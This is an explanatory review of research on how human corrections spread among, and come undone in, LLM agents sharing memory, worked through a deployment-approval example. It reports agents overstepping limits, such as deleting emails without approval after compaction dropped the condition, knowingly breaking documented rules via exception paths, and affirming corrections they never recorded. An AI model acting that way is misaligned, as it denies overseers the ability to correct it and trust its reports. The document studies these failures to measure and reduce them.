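# How human corrections spread, and come undone, among AI agents that share memory

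## What a correction is and where a team of agents keeps it

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks. The program gives the model an assignment, lets it call tools such as a file editor or a web browser, returns the results to it, and repeats this until the task ends. Several agents can work as a team. For example, one agent might plan while others carry out the plan and check the work. They can coordinate through records that all of them read.

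A correction is a change that a human makes to what an agent should do or believe. The human may change an instruction, revoke a plan or stop a behaviour. In a team, the human may well tell only one agent. The other agents, its peers, may never receive the correction, or may receive it and carry on as before. They may also follow it for a while and then go back to the old behaviour because they read the old instruction again in some record. Whether peers adopt the correction and keep following it depends largely on where its text is stored and where the old text remains.

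### Why a correction exists only as text

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, put the working of an agent into one line:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a user's message or a tool's output, and retrieves some text $m_t$ from its memory. The model's weights $\theta$, the billions of numbers set by training, determine how likely each possible next action $a_t$ is, given $o_t$, $m_t$ and a fixed system instruction $I$.

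A user's correction can enter this formula through the instruction, the observation or the memory. It does not normally enter through the weights, because training fixes them before the agent starts work and running the model only reads them. The model is also stateless, so it carries nothing over from one call to the next. Each call starts from the text that the surrounding software, called the scaffold, assembles for it. So a user who types "from now on, get two approvals" has added a line to a record, and the agent can follow that line only in calls whose prompt contains it or a restatement of it.

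*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, describes some research systems that do change weights during use. One, TMEM, writes distilled lessons into small add-on weight matrices while a task is running. Corrections stored this way would hardly be easier to manage, because nobody can find and delete a fact in a weight matrix as they would a row in a database.

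For most agents, a correction lasts as long as the record that contains it. Many agents reset after each task and lose the correction. Agents that keep records between sessions can preserve it, but those records can also preserve the instruction it was meant to replace.

### The deployment example

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) studies five systems that store memories for agents. One test scenario uses a withdrawn company rule about releasing software, "one reviewer suffices". The study also includes experiments in which three agents shared one store. An executor carried out the task, a reviewer answered a separate question about what the policy required, and a planner worked out what applied to the next request.

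Suppose a company replaces the rule "one reviewer suffices to deploy" with "two reviewers are required". These reviewers are people who approve code changes, whereas the reviewer agent is software that checks deployments against the rule. A human tells only the executor agent about the new rule, so the reviewer agent and the planner agent are its peers. At that moment the new rule is only in the executor's context, while the old one may be in a dozen places.

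### The context window and the message history

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in in one call, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models with windows of 400,000 to about a million tokens. Each agent's context is private unless the scaffold passes something on. The scaffold fills the window from the message history, a running record of the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of tool calls, in order.

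A correction is added to the executor's history without erasing the old rule, so the model has to infer from the order and wording of the messages that the later rule applies. The peers' histories may contain the old rule and nothing that contradicts it.

Changing the rule at its source does not repair those histories either. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give the example of an agent that reads a shop's settings file, where free shipping starts at 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent says no, because its history still has the old number. They call an observation stale when it remains in the agent's context but no longer matches what the agent would get by reading the same source again.

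To see how often this misleads an agent, they altered source files immediately after the agent had read them, in 40 question-answering tasks. All three models solved all 40 when nothing changed. With the change, they solved 20, 15 and 24. An alert saying only that the file had been modified raised those figures to 26, 23 and 31, although the agents had a tool for reading the file again. The change was deliberately timed to cause errors, so these figures are a poor guide to how often agents go wrong in ordinary work, and the changed text was a fact in a document rather than a rule. But the same mechanism applies to the deployment team. If the reviewer agent read "one reviewer suffices" this morning, editing the policy file at noon doesn't update the agent's copy.

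### Summaries

A long task can fill the context window. Most scaffolds deal with this by compaction. When the history reaches a threshold, typically 90 to 95% of the limit, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise the work so far, discards the older messages and continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that the vast majority of popular agents work this way. It also notes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, warns users after a compaction that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

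A correction that exists only in the message history survives compaction only if the summary repeats it. Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions and extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them according to one judging model and 24.5% according to another. Summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone and 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, which would include a rule about approvals.

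They hypothesize that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules. The agent can also recover much of what it has built by reading its own files, whereas a user's remark about procedure may exist only in the text being summarized. In a separate experiment, they gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the model had instructions to include constraints. Each summary drew on the previous one, so later summaries also lacked any rule that an earlier one had omitted.

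In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until instructed. The summary left out that condition and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user prompted the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

What the scaffold keeps word for word also matters. In *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents to work through compactions, the model writes a "handoff summary for another agent", and the scaffold keeps the original task prompt next to it. If that prompt contained the one-reviewer rule and the correction came later, the old rule would reappear in full after every compaction, while the correction would survive only if the summary included it. Salle and colleagues used a different scaffold, OpenCode, where the summary also replaces the user's first message,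 so both rules would depend on the summary. One variant they tried saves the entire earlier history to a file and tells the agent where to find it, which preserves both the correction and the old rule.

### The shared store and similarity search

Shared memory is any record that several agents read and at least one of them writes, such as a database, a file, a message board or a common log. Agents with larger context windows still need it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a longer window gives an agent more working space but no storage that lasts across sessions, and no way to delete entries or control who reads them. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) adds that a team's store must also determine which version of an entry is current, control how entries pass between agents, and record where each entry came from (its provenance).

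The shared store is the obvious way for a correction to reach the peers, since one write would make it available to all of them. In the deployment example, nobody has made that write. The human spoke to the executor, but the store still contains the entry "one reviewer suffices to deploy".

If someone withdraws the entry, the store may delete it or may keep it and mark it invalid, which is called soft revocation. Keeping the entry is useful because an auditor may need to know which rule was in force when a deployment went out. But the text can still be found. Shen and colleagues found that none of the five systems they tested enforced revocation in every case.

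Agents commonly search such stores by similarity of meaning. An embedding model turns each entry into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The same model converts the agent's question, and the store returns the entries whose lists are closest to the question's, ten of them in most of the tests by Shen and colleagues. If the executor asks "Can I deploy now that Maria has approved the change?", the store is likely to return both the one-reviewer rule and the two-reviewer rule, because both concern that subject. Similarity doesn't show which rule is in force. The agent usually receives only the text of the entries, without their dates or any mark of revocation, so the two contradictory rules appear equally valid.

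Luo and colleagues mention stores that weigh an entry's age and importance as well as its similarity. Age is an imperfect guide, though, because an old rule can still be in force, and a recent note can repeat a rule that the company has since withdrawn.

### Plans and other records made from the rule

Agents also write their own records, such as notes, summaries and plans, based on what they have read. These derived records can outlast the entry they came from.

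The clearest case is a stored plan, as described in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026). A planner stores a plan to ship an order, based on the third version of a requirement. A cancellation then produces a fourth version, but nobody replaces the plan. Another agent fetches the latest plan and the latest requirement, follows the plan, and ships the cancelled order. A check that both records are up to date would have passed, because each is the newest of its kind. But the plan is still based on the third version of the requirement, and the second agent receives it without the observations behind it. The planner in the deployment team could likewise have stored "get one approval, then release on Friday", and that would remain the newest release plan in the store after the rule had changed.

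Notes can also preserve the conclusion of an old rule. Shen and colleagues point out that if an agent deploys with one approval, as an old rule allowed, and records its decision, the note remains in the store as an ordinary, current entry even after the rule is withdrawn. Ding and colleagues add two kinds of record that people rarely think of as memory, task ledgers and stored skills. A task ledger lists open work, and a stored skill is a procedure that an agent saved after it worked once and can run again. In their reading of the literature, systems that correct a fact rarely revisit the summaries, skills and commitments that depend on it.

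### What must change for a correction to hold

A changed instruction replaces one text with another. The change holds if every agent that acts on the matter has the new text in its context when it acts, and if the old text has been deleted or visibly marked as replaced. Because there is a new text, an agent that searches for the subject may find it.

Revoking a plan requires changing the rule behind it, withdrawing the plan and the ledger items and scheduled actions that came from it, and stopping any agent that is halfway through. Otherwise the agent may resume work that a human has cancelled. A deployment that has already gone out needs separate repair, because editing a record won't undo it.

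Stopping a behaviour can be even harder, because there may be no instruction to withdraw. The executor might deploy after the first approval because its history is full of deployments made that way. The prohibition then has to be in its context every time it might deploy, and it must stop using the old examples as a pattern. Prohibitions are also among the details that summaries most often omit, and a summary without one still looks complete.

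The new deployment rule may require all of this at once. The company has changed an instruction, the plan for Friday's release rests on the old one, and the executor is in the habit of going ahead after one approval. Telling the executor about the new rule adds it to the executor's message history but does not by itself change any of the following.

| Place | What may survive there |
|---|---|
| Executor's message history | The old rule, further up than the correction |
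| Executor's later summaries | The old rule, if the summary drops the correction |
| Saved copies of earlier histories | The full text of the old rule |
| Histories of the reviewer and planner agents | The rule as they read it before the change |
| Summaries of the reviewer and planner agents | A shortened version of the old rule |
| System instructions and original task prompts | The old rule, if an operator wrote it there |
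| The rule's entry in the shared store | The old rule, unmarked, or marked invalid but still present |
| Decision notes in the shared store | "Deployed with one approval, as policy allows" |
| Message boards and common logs | Earlier advice to deploy on one approval, and examples of agents doing so |
| The planner's stored release plan | A step that asks for one approval |
| Task ledger and scheduled actions | An open item to deploy once the first approval arrives |
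| Stored skills and scripts | A procedure that checks for one approval |
| Model weights | Habits from earlier work, only in systems that update weights during use |

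## Three ways a correction can fail, and how to measure each

Suppose ten peers now work alongside the executor on the deployment team. A human tells the executor that deployments need two reviewers, and a week later one of the peers deploys after a single approval. The peer may never have received the correction, may have received it but not acted on it, or may have followed it for some days and then reverted to the old rule. The deployment looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. A peer that never received the new rule needs to be told it, whereas telling a reverted peer again may achieve little if the old rule is still in the store.

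### Reach, adoption and reversion

Reach, $R$, is the share of peers whose context comes to contain the correction. Adoption, $A$, is the share of those peers that act on it. Reversion, $V$, is the share of the adopting peers that later return to the old behaviour. If peers that never receive the correction keep the old behaviour, the share that complies in the end is

$$C_{\text{final}} = R \times A \times (1 - V)$$

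Suppose the correction reaches 8 of the 10 peers, 6 of those 8 comply, and 2 of those 6 later revert. Then $R = 0.8$, $A = 0.75$ and $V = 1/3$, so final compliance is 40%. A test right after the correction would measure only $R \times A$, which is 60%.

| Peers | Received the correction? | First deployment | Later deployment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | Old rule | Old rule | No reach |
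| 2 | Yes | Old rule | Old rule | No adoption |
| 2 | Yes | New rule | Old rule | Reversion |
| 4 | Yes | New rule | New rule | The correction held |

The 40% alone doesn't show where the correction failed. The figure would also be 40% if the correction reached only four of the ten peers and all four kept to it, or if all ten received it and complied but six later reverted.

The formula makes two simplifying assumptions, and there is evidence against both. One is that peers without the correction never comply. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took corrections that users had given to coding agents and checked whether agents complied with them in later tasks. Agents that had received none of the users' rules still satisfied 31.6% of the checks. If $b$ is the rate of this accidental compliance, the formula gains a term $(1 - R) \times b$. With $b = 0.316$, final compliance in the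 example would be about 46% rather than 40%. Accidental compliance also inflates measured adoption, because some of the six compliant peers would have waited for a second approval even without the correction.

The other assumption is that a peer which ignores the correction at first never takes it up later. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) put agents through two-turn conversations and counted movement in both directions. When a user replied with a neutral "can you double-check that?", compliant answers stayed compliant 80–100% of the time, and non-compliant answers frequently became compliant. With one model, GLM, it went the other way: compliant answers eroded and violations persisted. If $L$ is the share of initially non-compliant but reached peers that come round later, then

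$$C_{\text{final}} = R \times [A(1 - V) + (1 - A)L]$$

Compliance could fall from six peers to four because two reverted, or because four reverted while the two that had ignored the correction adopted it. The totals are the same in both cases, so a test has to follow each peer individually.

Reversion also depends on how long one waits. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how a falsehood spreads through a team, using the probability that an agent adopts it from another's output and the rate at which agents drop it each round. Agents can drop a correction over time too. If 10% of the peers still following the new rule reverted each round, the reversion rate $V$ would be 34% after four rounds and 65% after ten. Real teams may not lose the same fraction every round, but a reversion rate means little without the number of rounds or decisions it covers.

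### What counts as receiving a correction

A message posted to a team may not reach anyone. In a pilot for *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), one agent posted a message in a team chat, and the software notified the others, who had to open the chat to read it. Thirty-six agents submitted their work right after their first test run. The notice arrived after they had decided to submit, and none of them read the message. A second pilot attached the notice to a tool result that each agent had not yet seen, and it arrived before the agent's next decision. If the message in the first pilot had been a correction, a tester who counted posts would have blamed those 36 agents for ignoring it and recorded reach among them as 100%, when it was actually zero.

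The best evidence of reach is a log of the text that went into each call to the model. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, built a recorder that works at the model call. It distinguishes memory entries that appeared in full from those clipped by a length limit, and marks the rest as unknown. Clipping matters because a peer might receive "the rule on deployments has changed" without the sentence that gives the new number of reviewers.

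A peer may also receive the whole correction, follow it, and then lose it when the scaffold summarises the peer's history. If the peer then goes back to one reviewer, this is reversion rather than a failure of reach, because the correction had already changed what the peer did.

### What counts as acting on it

Xu and colleagues applied their method to 8,000 recorded runs of coding agents with three memory systems. A judging model compared each delivered entry with what the agent could already see, then followed the agent's later actions. Agents left between 51% and 80% of the relevant entries unused, depending on the system. These entries were mostly advice from earlier work, which an agent may reasonably ignore, so the figures don't measure disobedience. The rate of solved tasks revealed little about what happened to the entries, since it stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the rate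 for agents with no memory. A test of adoption therefore has to measure the behaviour that the correction was meant to change, which in the example is the number of approvals before each deployment rather than whether the deployment succeeded.

Behaviour that matches the correction is still weak evidence that the correction caused it. Xu and colleagues have the judge check whether earlier information or plans already explain an action before crediting it to a memory. If a peer was already planning to wait for a second approval when it received the new rule, its waiting shows that it complied with the rule but is little evidence that it adopted it.

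The timing of the test also matters. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) found that a misleading memory can have a large effect on the outcome of a task even when few agents act on it in their first step. The memories described strategies that agents could use only once they reached the relevant part of the task. Likewise, a peer that is still writing code has had no chance to apply a rule about approvals, so testing it then would not show whether it follows the rule.

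An agent that states the new rule accurately but acts on the old one has not adopted the correction. Such cases are common. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined 1,016 violations of a documented rule, and in 99.1% of them the rule had appeared in a tool result. In 87 of a sample of 98 violations, the agent had written the rule down in its own reasoning before acting. Zhou and colleagues also saw agents repeat a rule in their plans but fail to carry it through to the finished work. When the researchers put users' rules directly into the prompt, agents satisfied only 55% of the checks.

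*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) measures this gap. Seven models wrote research proposals under fixed constraints while a scripted user pressed them for improvements with requests like "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, the model had to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation, so its answer never entered the main one. The "knows-but-violates" rate is the share of these runs in which the model's last restatement was at least 80% accurate but its final proposal stretched or broke a constraint. The original constraints stayed in the prompt throughout, so forgetting can't explain the violations.

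This rate ran from 7.9% for the best model to 93.4% for the worst with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.4 judging the same models. In most of the cases Opus counted, the model had stretched a constraint rather than plainly broken it, and the rate depends heavily on how much stretching a judge allows. A rule about approvals is easier to score, because a deployment's approvals can be counted in a log.

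An agent can partly adopt some corrections. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a user asks for material on Indian classical music theory. The agent recommends suitable resources but links them to the user's old interest in Pacific Island texts and rhythms. For corrections of this kind, a graded score is more informative than a yes-or-no score, which will either miss the old information's influence or count it as outright failure.

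### Compliance without a choice

A peer may also comply only because it can't do anything else. Suppose 2 of the 6 compliant peers used a deployment tool that rejects anything with fewer than two approvals. Their compliance doesn't show whether they adopted the correction, so the measurement should exclude them, which makes adoption 4 out of 6 instead of 6 out of 8. If they are counted as adopters, and someone later removes the tool's check and they deploy on one approval, the test will record two reversions even though neither peer had given up the old behaviour.

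Some published scoring schemes allow for this. The checks by Zhou and colleagues return "satisfied", "violated", "not applicable" or "unknown". "Unknown" means the evidence was insufficient, and it doesn't count as compliance. *MemoSync* (2026) is a tool developers use to manage what a coding agent remembers. After each turn, it reports whether a remembered rule was violated, shaped what the agent did, wasn't required in that turn, or had no visible effect. Only "shaped" comes close to adoption as defined here.

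Testers shouldn't assume too quickly that an action was unavailable, though. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents most often committed violations by taking a path meant for exceptions after finding the normal path blocked, which happened in 52 of 178 judged runs. So if a peer finds the deployment tool blocked and doesn't use the emergency release script, that is some evidence that it adopted the correction.

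### Reversion and persistence

Persistence means that the old behaviour never stopped. In the table above, four peers persisted, two without the correction and two despite having it. Reversion requires that the peer followed the new rule at least once before returning to the old behaviour.

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, show both patterns in one run of a single agent. The agent moved through a text-based simulation and kept a short written memory. After every step, a model rewrote this memory using the previous version, the last action and the new observation. Choi and colleagues followed two false claims through successive versions. The first was that the agent was in the bathroom, and the second was that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. Throughout the stretch they analysed, the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty.

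An observation then reported both facts. The next version of the memory corrected the location but kept the false claim about the pot. That claim survived several more updates, despite repeated observations of an empty pot. It eventually became too vague to judge true or false, then disappeared, and no version ever said that the pot was empty. The corrected location later became wrong again.

The claim about the pot is persistence, and the claim about the location is what Choi and colleagues call recurrence. Someone who looked only at the start and after the relapse would have found the agent in the wrong room both times and concluded that the error had never gone away. So a test of reversion needs at least three observations: the old behaviour before the correction, the new behaviour after it, and a later check.

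The disappearance of the claim about the pot points to another risk. A note can drop the one-reviewer rule without stating the two-reviewer rule, and an agent that reads it may fall back on whatever else it finds. Similarly, a peer that has had nothing to deploy since the correction has stopped deploying on one approval, but nobody knows what it would do next time.

Choi and colleagues picked this run after the fact because it illustrated the patterns, so it can't show how common they are. The run also tracks claims in a memory, not actions. It does show that the two histories can occur side by side in the same agent, under the same procedure for updating its memory.

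### Exposure and action

Why would a peer revert? One route is that it searches the shared store and gets the withdrawn rule back. Shen and colleagues separate this into two events. Exposure occurs when the store returns the revoked record to an agent that queries it. The agent then either acts on the record or doesn't. By the ordinary rules of probability,

$$P(\text{old action}) = P(E)\,P(\text{old action} \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(\text{old action} \mid \text{not } E)$$

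where $E$ stands for exposure. If agents that haven't seen the revoked record never take the old action, the last term is zero and this shortens to

$$P(\text{old action}) = P(E) \times P(\text{old action} \mid E)$$

$P(E)$ depends on the store and its search settings, while $P(\text{old action} \mid E)$ depends on the model and what else is in its prompt.

The results fit the short form well. In 2,430 trials in which the store kept the revoked rule out of the agent's context, no agent took the action the rule had allowed. Two systems returned the revoked rule in all 81 combinations of scenario and model, so $P(E)$ was 1. Agents using those two systems took the old action in 699 of 1,620 trials, so $P(\text{old action} \mid E)$ was 43.1%.

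One of these systems, mem0, normally filters out expired entries, but Shen and colleagues had switched the filter off. They compared runs with the filter on and off, using the same data, models and stored text. Old actions occurred 341 times with the filter off and not at all in 810 trials with it on, so the whole difference came from exposure.

Testers need to detect exposure from the text itself, because the store's own marks can be missing. Shen and colleagues also gave systems ordinary prose saying that one rule replaced another, and the software had to infer that the old rule was void. One system, cognee, recorded no revocation in any of the nine scenarios, and agents using it still took the old action in 44 of 810 trials. Counting exposure only when a marked record was returned would have put $P(E)$ at zero there, and the short formula would have predicted no old actions. Where a store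 reported no status, Shen and colleagues compared wording. A returned entry counted as the revoked rule if it contained at least 30% of that rule's significant words and its overlap with the old rule exceeded its overlap with the new one by at least 15 percentage points. They warn that in these prose tests a case labelled "unexposed" may be an exposure their detector missed.

The short form is also unsafe when the correction was meant to stop a habit. A model may deploy after one approval without ever having read a rule that allows it. Then the last term of the full equation isn't zero, and a tester has to measure it and subtract it. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAPA*, do something similar for errors by agents that act in simulated physical environments. Their error propagation rate for a gap of $k$ steps is

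$$\text{EPR}_k = P(\text{error at } t+k \mid \text{error at } t) - P(\text{error at } t+k \mid \text{no error at } t)$$

A value of 0.4 at three steps means that an error raises the chance of another error three steps later by 40 percentage points. The subtraction removes errors that would have happened anyway.

If peers can meet the old rule again only through the store, $V$ is itself a product of exposure and action. Suppose the store returns the old rule to 4 of the 6 compliant peers, and half of those act on it. Then $V = 2/3 \times 1/2 = 1/3$, as in the example. A filter on the store would lower the $2/3$, and a different model or prompt might lower the $1/2$. The 43.1% from Shen and colleagues can't simply replace that $1/2$, because each agent in those trials read the store once and decided once, so none had a record of following the new rule. Such a record might make agents more resistant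 to the old rule.

### Recurrence after a repair

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, measure something close to reversion. They study methods for repairing an agent's memory and answer after a faulty record has misled it. A case counts as recovered if the repaired agent's answer contains all the required facts and none that come from the fault. For each recovered case they then start a fresh agent, load only the active entries of the repaired memory, and run the user's last request again. If a fact from the fault reappears, or a required fact is missing, the failure has recurred. They exclude cases that their scoring rules can't decide, and so

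$$\text{Recurrence} = \frac{N_{\text{recurred}}}{N_{\text{recurred}} + N_{\text{held}}}$$

Starting a new agent isolates the effect of the memory, because the agent has no message history or peers from which to pick up the old behaviour. For the same reason, the measure would miss a reversion that starts in a conversation or with a peer. It also counts a missing fact as recurrence, even when the agent has lost the right answer without going back to the wrong one.

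The bigger difficulty is that recurrence is calculated only over recovered cases, so a method that repairs very little can score very well. In one set of 50 tasks, wiping the entire memory gave a recurrence of 0%, the best score of any method, but it had recovered only three cases (6%). Conversely, in another test, the rollback method that Wang and colleagues propose recovered 94.1% of the cases where an outdated record had survived an update, but 78.1% of those recoveries failed on the rerun. Multiplying recovery by one minus recurrence gives the share of all cases that stayed repaired, which was 6% after the wipe and about 21% with the rollback method.

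Reporting $V$ alone can also mislead. If only one of ten peers accepts a correction and that peer never goes back, reversion is zero even though the other nine never accepted it. $V$ therefore needs to be reported with $R$ and $A$.

### Going back for a good reason

Suppose a peer that had been waiting for two approvals deploys an urgent fix after one, because a human has since exempted emergencies from the two-approval rule. Its behaviour matches the old rule, but this shouldn't count as reversion because the correction no longer covers emergencies. It should count if the peer acted on the old rule, or on a note that an agent had derived from it.

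Wang and colleagues use a test that could help tell these apart. Their repair method traces everything that may depend on a faulty record, then keeps a step if at least one piece of its direct evidence is neither faulty nor among the affected items. Applied to the urgent fix, the human's exemption would justify the deployment, while a decision note reading "deployed with one approval, as policy allows" would not, because the note came from the old rule. The test is deliberately lenient, so it keeps a plan that sets both a destination and a budget if one sound source supports the destination, even when nothing sound supports the budget. Similarly, a peer could pass the test by citing a genuine message that the fix is urgent, although that message is no evidence that one approval was enough. For corrections, the independent evidence would have to cover the specific point that the human changed.

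It would also have to come from someone entitled to change the rule. Agents that break a rule can usually offer a justification. In the sample that *Unfinished-Bench* judged, the most common one was the user's own goal, which agents gave in 83% of violations. A peer that deploys on one approval because the user wants the release out today has a reason, but the user already had that goal before the correction.

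## Whether the correction reaches the other agents

When a human tells only the executor that deployments need two reviewers, the new rule has some way to go before a peer can read it. The executor has to write it into the shared store, the store has to accept the entry and make it searchable, and a peer has to retrieve it. If the peers have no other source, reach is the product of these steps:

$$R = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{searchable} \mid \text{accepted}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{searchable})$$

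If each step worked 90% of the time, a correction would reach about 66% of peers on average. Writing, acceptance and indexing happen once for the whole team, so a failure at any of them would keep the new rule from every peer. That would happen in about 27 of every 100 corrections, and in the other 73 about nine peers in ten would get the rule. Studies have measured these steps on different systems, so multiplying their results would not give the reach in any real team.

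### Whether the agent writes it down

In many systems, the agent decides what to save. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents save what a user tells them. They tested single agents, not teams, using sixteen models in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each of 1,600 tasks, a scripted user makes a claim during a five-turn chat. The claim is usually questionable, for example that discarding belongings is never the right way to deal with a cluttered room. The researchers then wipe the conversation, keeping only the notes the agent chose to save, and ask three questions in a new chat.

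Depending on the model, agents saved the claim in 20.0% to 72.8% of runs with Hermes-Agent and in 10.1% to 53.9% with OpenClaw. With OpenClaw, agents saved 77% of claims phrased as a repeatable procedure but only 7% of those phrased as a personal opinion. So agents would probably save "before every deployment, check for two approvals" more often than "I think one reviewer is a bit thin".

Even when an agent agreed to remember or apply the claim, it wrote the claim down in only 68.6% of runs. So a human who gets the reply "Understood, two approvals from now on" can't assume the rule is in the store. Agents may save real corrections more often, because declining to save a questionable claim is often the right decision.

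*HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for memory systems, defines an omission rate that fits corrections better: the number of updates a system missed divided by the number it should have made. Wrong updates have a separate rate, so a store that never recorded the new rule would count differently from one that wrongly recorded it as requiring three reviewers.

### Taking a claim back in conversation or editing the notes

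Mao and colleagues also tested ways of undoing a claim, using one model, MiniMax-M3, in both frameworks. They added two correction turns between the first chat and the follow-up questions. In one version, the user took the claim back in conversation. In another, the user asked the agent to correct or delete the saved note. In the third, the agent was told to treat all its notes as unverified.

A judging model then rated the follow-up answers on whether they agreed with the claim, used it in their reasoning, presented it as fact or extended it. A run failed a measure if any of its three answers scored at least 3 out of 5 on it. The figures below are averages of the four failure rates for questions on the same subject as the claim.

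| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| User takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| User asks the agent to edit the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Agent treats all notes as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Editing the notes cut failures by about six percentage points, roughly twice as much as taking the claim back. The differences look small partly because MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of runs, so most runs had no note to edit. An agent can also side with a claim it never saved. Across all tasks, including those whose questions moved to another subject, runs without a saved claim still failed 30.0% of the time with Hermes-Agent and 32.6% with OpenClaw. Two turns of editing brought the overall rates down to 29.9% and 30.9%, which is about as much improvement as could be expected from changing the notes.

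Oddly, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after agents edited them. A rough calculation from the Hermes-Agent figures suggests that deleted notes account for only a little over one point of the overall 5.4-point fall. Perhaps agents often kept the claim and added that the user had withdrawn it, which would be a soft revocation in plain prose.

The follow-up chat is much like a peer, because it starts without the conversation and has only the notes. A human who wants the two-reviewer rule to spread should therefore ask the executor to change the stored rule, and then check the entry. Telling agents to distrust all their notes gave the lowest failure rates here, but it would work less well for a team because the peers would distrust the new rule too.

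### How a duplicate check can reject a correction

Even if the executor tries to save the new rule, the store may reject it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* shows this in its evaluation of MemClaw, a commercial memory service that teams of agents can share. The researchers include MemClaw's makers and acknowledge that they are evaluating their own product, but they published the logs behind their figures and reported several unflattering results.

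Before MemClaw saves a new entry, a duplicate check compares its text with existing entries and rejects it if they are too similar. After MemClaw saves the entry, a contradiction detector looks for an older entry that gives a different value for the same thing. If it finds one, it marks the older entry as outdated and links the newer one to it. The detector doesn't run on entries that the duplicate check rejects.

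For each of 100 facts, such as the region in which a billing service runs, the researchers wrote two pairs of conflicting values, one with a short delay between the writes and one simultaneously. The duplicate check rejected 206 of the 400 writes. Both entries passed the check in only 90 of the 200 pairs, and in all 90 the newer entry superseded the older one within about six seconds.

The 206 rejections fell about evenly on the first and second entries of a pair. A first entry doesn't correct anything in its own pair, so the rejections can't all be counted as blocked corrections. Most were exact repeats of text already in the store. The researchers attributed the rejections partly to the order of the two checks and partly to the limited variety of their test texts, but could not separate these causes. The result for the 90 pairs is firmer, although it covers only simple facts with one value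 each.

The problem with the order of the checks is still real, because a correction tends to look very much like what it corrects. "One reviewer is required to deploy" and "two reviewers are required to deploy" share their subject and nearly all their words. Stores usually compare texts by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists of numbers from the embedding model point in the same direction:

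$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the directions are identical. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports this score for 98 pairs of facts. Duplicates averaged 0.800 and contradictions 0.812, so contradictions were, if anything, slightly more similar to the original than duplicates were. At every cut-off tested, at least a third of the entries flagged as duplicates were something else.

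The sample is small, but *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes the same weakness in another embedding model. Similarity scores were often above 0.95 for a statement and its negation, and for statements that differed only in a number. Changing one reviewer to two is an edit of the second kind. The paper adds fixed rules that stop the software from merging two statements when their numbers disagree or only one contains a negation.

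Such a rejection is also easy to misread. The error means that a matching entry already exists, so the executor could reasonably conclude that the two-reviewer rule has been recorded and carry on. The peers would then find only the old rule, still marked as active.

The MemClaw researchers propose running the contradiction detector first, or loosening the duplicate check, for entries with a structured statement of subject, property and value. For the deployment rule, this might be "deployment, reviewers required, two". But MemClaw makes these statements optional, and its detector checks only properties that the service lists as having a single value. An earlier version of the experiment used "deployment region", which was not on that list, and the detector never ran. A correction to an unlisted property could therefore pass the duplicate check and still leave the old rule active beside it.

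Other designs avoid the yes-or-no decision. In *AIM* (2026), a memory framework for several agents and users, a model decides whether an incoming entry is new, already known, or an update to a particular outdated entry. To protect privacy, it compares public entries only with other public ones, and a private entry only with the same user's private ones. If the executor saved the correction as private, the model would never compare it with the public one-reviewer rule. *MELD* (2026), a protocol for merging the memories of separate agents, tests whether two entries contradict each other before merging them based on similarity. This protects a correction as long as the test recognises the contradiction.

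Few researchers seem to have worked on validating a stored entry before agents rely on it. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 87 of 435 works dealt with this step, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it.

### How soon a peer can find it

Once MemClaw accepts an entry, other agents on the same team can usually find it quickly. In a separate experiment, one agent wrote 40 new facts to its team's store, and three other agents on the team searched for each fact for up to 30 seconds. They found it in 117 of 120 cases. In the other three, the search probably left the fact out of its results because other entries ranked higher. Two agents from outside the team also searched and found none of the facts, which is how the access rules are meant to work.

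To measure the delay, the researchers wrote eight more facts one at a time and started searching immediately after each write. The median delay was 0.83 seconds and the longest was just under two seconds. The first search found the fact every time, so the measured delay was the time one search takes.

An earlier version of the test reported a median of tens of seconds. It wrote all the facts first and then queued the searches, so it measured how long the searches waited in the queue. Anyone timing the spread of a correction could make the same mistake.

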